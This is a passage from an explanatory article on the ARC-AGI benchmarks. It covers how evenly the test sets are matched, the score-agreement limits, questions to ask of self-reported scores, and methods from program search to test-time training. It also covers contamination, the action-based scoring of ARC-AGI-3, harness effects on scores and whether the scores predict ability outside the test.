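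A better way to separate the causes is to have similar people try both sets under the same conditions. Chollet and colleagues used this kind of testing to build ARC-AGI-2. They calculated the share of participants who solved each task, then divided the tasks among three evaluation sets so that average human success differed by no more than one percentage point between sets. They put newly written tasks mainly in the hidden sets and left previously published ones in the public set.

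The sets may still not be equally hard for machines. The ARC Prize guide states that AI scores on them also match to within one percentage point, but the leading systems scored 3% or less when the benchmark was new, so their scores could hardly have differed much.

### The agreement limits

ARC Prize currently accepts a new score from an independent submission only if its public and semi-private results differ by no more than 10 percentage points for ARC-AGI-1, 3 for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3. The ARC-AGI-1 limit is wide because ARC Prize considers that benchmark's public tasks easier than its semi-private ones. Both the 2020 winner and Akyürek's team would exceed this limit. ARC Prize already treated gaps of more than 10 points as overfitting in 2024, but it still listed the score from Akyürek's team.

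The ARC-AGI-2 limit looks too strict for systems with mid-range scores. If a system solves half of such tasks on average, the difference between its scores on two random sets of 120 tasks will have a standard error of about 6.5 points. Even if the system had no unfair advantage on either set, the difference would exceed the 3-point limit more often than not. Matching the sets for difficulty reduces this random variation, but probably not by enough.

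For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation has contradicted itself about which set is harder. In April 2026 it called the public games "materially easier" than the hidden ones. In its current policy it says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones, and it doesn't explain the change. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores fit the earlier description, but that is only one model. The limit applies in both directions, so a system can pass it even if its gap is the reverse of the one the foundation now predicts.

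### Questions to ask of a reported score

In July 2026, Zeng and colleagues announced a score of about 99% on ARC-AGI-3, when GPT-5.6 Sol's verified score was below 8%. They stated clearly that their score was self-reported and came from the public games, but a headline might omit those details. This is why a reader should ask whether a score was verified and whether it came from the public games.

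- Which version of ARC did the system take, and which set? The 99% was for the 25 public games, while Sol's 7.8% was for the 55 semi-private ones.
- Who ran the test? The team ran this one itself. ARC Prize warns that self-reported scores often differ in the tasks and prompts behind them, so they aren't directly comparable.
- Could the developers or the model have seen the tasks? Anyone could play these games before the team built its system.
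- Did the developers keep the best of several results? The team first ran Claude Opus 4.8, then repeated every game that scored below 80 with the stronger Fable 5 and kept the higher score.
- What software surrounded the model, and what did the run cost? In their later paper, Zeng and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 58.7% on the public games with its ordinary coding tools and 99.2% with their harness.
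- How did the same system do on hidden tasks, and is any gap larger than chance would produce? The July announcement gave no semi-private score for the system.

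## How far a high score shows the intended ability

Even a verified score on hidden tasks does not show how the system found its answers. In 2019, Chollet predicted that a human-level ARC solver would be useful well beyond the test, and he imagined people programming it with a few demonstrations. He warned that the prediction might fail, especially if ARC had shortcuts that required no intelligence. He compared it to AI pioneer Allen Newell's hope in 1973 that work on chess programs would lead to broader abilities.

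### Program search

The first successful ARC programs relied on program search. The developer writes a library of small grid operations, such as "find the objects", "keep the largest" and "return its color". The program combines these operations in different orders, runs each combination on the demonstration inputs, and keeps the ones that reproduce every demonstration output. It then runs those combinations on the test input and submits their answers, usually starting with the shortest.

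With 100 operations there are a million three-step programs, and a computer can try them all in minutes. One of them solves the invented "largest object" task from earlier. Each extra step multiplies the number of programs by 100, so finding a six-step rule means searching through a trillion programs.

The winning program of 2020 scored 20% this way. According to the 2024 competition report by Chollet and colleagues, 49% of the private tasks were solved by at least one entry. That figure would be too generous as a score, because nobody could have known in advance which entry to trust on which task. Some of the answers were also probably lucky, since *ARC-AGI-3* counts 913 teams in that contest.

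The figure is damaging evidence against the tasks, though. Developers chose their operations after studying the public tasks, and short combinations of those operations then solved many private ones. The private tasks had new rules, but the developers had in effect anticipated the operations that made up those rules. The amount of computation that search uses is not the objection, since Chollet's formula for intelligence doesn't count computation.

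Search also now needs much less computation. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a 2026 program that uses no neural network and solves 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, with 30 seconds of CPU time per task. It evolves its candidate programs instead of trying them all, and hand-written detectors for Core Knowledge concepts guide the search.

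### Practice on manufactured tasks

In 2024, researchers found ways to mass-produce ARC tasks, although Chollet had hoped that making the tasks by hand would make this difficult. Michael Hodel published a generator for each of the 400 public training tasks, which let developers make unlimited new examples of known rules. Wen-Ding Li and colleagues created new rules. They wrote a small set of puzzle programs by hand and had a language model write variations on them, which produced 400,000 tasks, 400 times as many as Chollet had made.

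The best systems of 2024 combined this kind of practice with test-time training. The solver starts with a model already trained on ARC-like tasks and trains it further on the current task's demonstration pairs. Three pairs are very little data, so the solver makes more by rotating the grids, mirroring them and swapping colors. It can then train the model on exercises such as predicting the third output from the other two pairs. After answering, the solver restores the original model before starting the next task.

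The ARChitects' winning score of 53.5% came from this approach. Another team, MindsAI, reached 55.5% but didn't publish its code, which the prize required.

Test-time training is closer to what Chollet wanted than blind search is, because the model learns something from the demonstrations. But the score can't show how much of the model's performance came from that learning and how much came from earlier training.

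A score is clearer evidence of the intended ability when the system has had no earlier practice. CompressARC scored 20% with no earlier training. It has 76,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), according to Chollet and colleagues, while the model behind the winning entry of 2025 has four billion. CompressARC looks for the most compact description of the puzzle, which takes about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card. It has almost no experience, though it does have priors, because its designers built in some assumptions about symmetry.

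The score roughly doubles if a network may also learn from the other public puzzles. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small model from scratch on the public puzzles in an hour and a half, with the test answers hidden. The model scored 44% on the public evaluation tasks, which any developer can study, so the result isn't directly comparable with the ARChitects' 53.5%. Still, by Chollet's definition, reaching this score with so little data is stronger evidence of intelligence than reaching a somewhat higher one after training on a very large number of similar puzzles.

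### Reasoning models and what they already know

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored far higher than all of these. o3 is a reasoning model, a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. A preview version scored 76% on the semi-private tasks at about $200 a task, and 88% at about $20,000 a task. GPT-4o, which answers without such a chain, had scored 5%.

One of the better arguments for ARC's design is that years of larger models and more training data barely raised scores. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that models without extended reasoning were still doing poorly in March 2026 on the 2019 puzzles. Simply storing more text therefore did not give models whatever ARC measures.

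The result also started a dispute, because OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training tasks. Critics saw this as coaching for the test. Chollet's side replied that the training set is meant to be used for training.

The reply is correct about the rules of the test. But the people who took ARC didn't need hundreds of practice puzzles, and the score doesn't show how well o3 would have done without them. Testing the same model without that training would have shown how much it helped, but ARC Prize hadn't done this when it announced the result.

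By the end of 2025, the foundation was worried about a broader kind of overfitting. Chollet and colleagues argue that a model can now overfit to ARC without memorizing any hidden tasks, if those tasks are similar enough to the public ones and the model has seen enough puzzles of that kind. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could do this deliberately. A model invents new tasks and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, little on the real test would be unfamiliar to the model.

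A line in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think has been cited as evidence that the model had seen ARC material in training. The model had received a task as rows of integers, with no mention of ARC or colors, yet it referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are ARC's usual color codes.

The line is good evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC material, but weak evidence that this raised its score, since ARC puzzles and code are widely available online and a model could learn the color codes without getting better at the puzzles. Chollet and colleagues believe the effect is real but say they can't measure its size or tell whether it was intentional.

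### Whether a model can reuse the rule

A model that has learned a task's rule should be able to use it for more than filling in one grid. *PotARCin* (September 2026) tests this with five further exercises on each of the 400 public training tasks. The model has to write a program that carries out the rule, judge which of five new pairs follow it, invent a new pair, repair a corrupted one, and work backward from an output to a possible input.

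The three strongest models in the study (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) produced the right output grid for 84–89% of the tasks. But each of the five models tested passed all five exercises on only 21–58% of the tasks. Kimi K2.5 got fewer grids right than MiniMax M2.5 (63.4% against 72.9%) but passed all five exercises nearly twice as often (38.6% against 20.6%).

Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that passed each of five unrelated exercises 85% of the time would pass all five only 44% of the time. To allow for this, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks where it had passed every exercise. Five different exercises exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for five rounds of the same exercise, so varying the exercises exposed some extra failures, but not many.

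When a model had written a correct program for the rule and then failed another exercise, its program agreed with the wrong answer only 21.1% of the time, so in most of these cases the model had contradicted a rule it could state. However, every exercise began in a fresh session where the model couldn't see its program, so it may have found the rule on one attempt and missed it on the next. GPT-5.4 passed all five exercises on 185 tasks in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 tasks were in both groups.

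Unreliability would explain much of this just as well as a lack of understanding. The study also has no human scores for comparison, and people might make mistakes on some of these exercises too.

The researchers also wrote 50 new tasks, on which the models passed all five exercises only 1–8% of the time. This could be because familiarity with the public tasks had been helping the models, or because the new tasks are harder. The researchers estimate that they are harder than ARC-AGI-1. For now, the safest conclusion is that a correct grid overstates how dependably a model can use the rule behind it.

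### Longer rules in ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 was the first revision to address weaknesses in the original benchmark. A typical task requires the solver to combine several rules, apply rules in sequence, or work out a symbol's meaning from the demonstrations. The longer rules are intended to make brute-force search harder. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people take about 300 seconds on such a task, compared with 30 on an ARC-AGI-1 task.

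The changes in ARC-AGI-2 did much less to stop practice. The format stayed the same, so developers could keep generating similar tasks to train on. NVARC, the team that won in 2025 with 24%, generated many such tasks and added test-time training, at a cost of $0.20 a task. Extra rounds of checking also helped commercial models. Chollet and colleagues verified that Poetiq's software, which has a model repeatedly revise its answers, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost from $0.81 to $31 a task.

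Yi-Chia Chen, competing under the name Fields Model, scored 91.25% in the 2026 competition, well above the human score of 66%. Chen's system ran offline on private tasks, and Faisal reports that all the winning solutions are open source, so leaked answers are an unlikely explanation. The system can evidently solve puzzles it has never seen, but we can't tell from the score how many similar puzzles it was trained on first.

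### Counting moves in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 changes the format to interactive games, following Chollet's 2019 suggestion that a solver should have to ask for its information. The player sees a 64×64 grid in up to 16 colors and has at most five keys, an undo button and a way to click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

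Scoring depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time:

level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)²

If the human baseline is 20 actions and the agent takes 40, the ratio is 0.5 and the score is its square, 0.25. Without the square, the agent would get half credit for taking twice as many actions, which the foundation considered too generous. The baseline is roughly the median among testers who finished that level. It leaves out those who gave up, so it is a tougher standard than the typical tester's performance.

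An agent that beats the baseline earns a small bonus. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which allows a level score of up to 1.32, although the accompanying text gives the maximum as 1.15. The bonus can make up for slow play on another level but can't raise a game's score above 100%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so an agent that matches the baseline on the first four and fails the last gets 10/15, or 67%.

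Scoring by the number of actions is much closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence than scoring by the share of puzzles solved. Each action gives the player more experience, so a player scores higher by learning from less of it. Blind trial and error worked on many of the 2019 puzzles, but now every move lowers the score.

The best official score was 0.5% at the launch in March 2026 and 7.8% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 led at 81.2%, according to Faisal.

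### The same model with a different memory

Those scores come from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model writes down between moves. The foundation also tests models with a Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
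| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The first row compares each harness's best result, and those results came from different reasoning settings. When both harnesses use the "high" setting, the gap is wider, 54.8% against 99.9%.

OpenAI had already complained about the Standard setup. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing the record tripled GPT-5.6's scores. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with these settings.

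OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but the argument is good. The two settings contain no hints about the games, and human players don't forget their reasoning after every move. The Provider Adapter score therefore seems the better guide to whether a system has the ability. The Standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies, because it runs every model the same way.

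*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that gains from harnesses with built-in strategies don't carry over to unfamiliar games. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on games the researchers hadn't seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

### What the scores say about efficiency

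ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. On this measure, the best systems now learn an unfamiliar game from as little interaction as people do, which is a large change from March. The result is the most direct evidence about efficiency that any version of ARC has produced.

However, the measure counts only actions inside the game. *ARC-AGI-3* states that reasoning steps don't count as actions, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves. Astra's score of 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The human testers received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, which comes to $21 a game at most.

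Cost in dollars is a rough measure, and prices will probably fall. Astra's results also show that more reasoning can lower the total cost. With the Standard harness, Astra cost $26,098 at its highest reasoning setting and $48,090 at medium, because it played better at the highest setting and needed fewer moves.

The action count leaves out earlier training, which is a more serious gap. *ARC-AGI-3* treats training on games like those in the benchmark as a form of overfitting, but a tester who sees only a model's moves can't tell whether the model trained this way. Keeping the hidden games unlike the public ones makes such training less useful but doesn't rule it out. A score of 100% therefore shows human-level efficiency in using new experience, given everything the model already knew.

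### Whether the scores predict anything else

Chollet's prediction was about usefulness outside the test. *ARC-AGI-3* claims that the earlier versions had predictive power because ARC-AGI-1 signalled the arrival of reasoning models and progress on ARC-AGI-2 came as coding agents became commercially valuable. The timing fits, but most measures of AI rose during those two years, and the paper doesn't calculate how well ARC scores predict performance at any other work. A proper study would compare many models from the same period and check whether higher ARC scores predict better performance at unfamiliar jobs, beyond what other benchmarks already predict.

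Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether scores reflect broader ability. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 when, as OpenAI pointed out, it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Its low score clearly did not indicate low ability, though the harness may have been the cause. CompressARC, by contrast, can solve a fifth of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks but produces only colored grids. Case and Danger's search method is a more encouraging example, since they adapted it to recover known equations in physics and the life sciences from noisy data. But they had to adapt it themselves, whereas Chollet had imagined a solver that would need only a few demonstrations.

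Researchers could now test his prediction, because the winning ARC-AGI-2 systems are open to anyone. They could give Chen's solver a few examples of an everyday task, such as reformatting a table or sorting records by an unstated rule, and see whether it can complete a new example.
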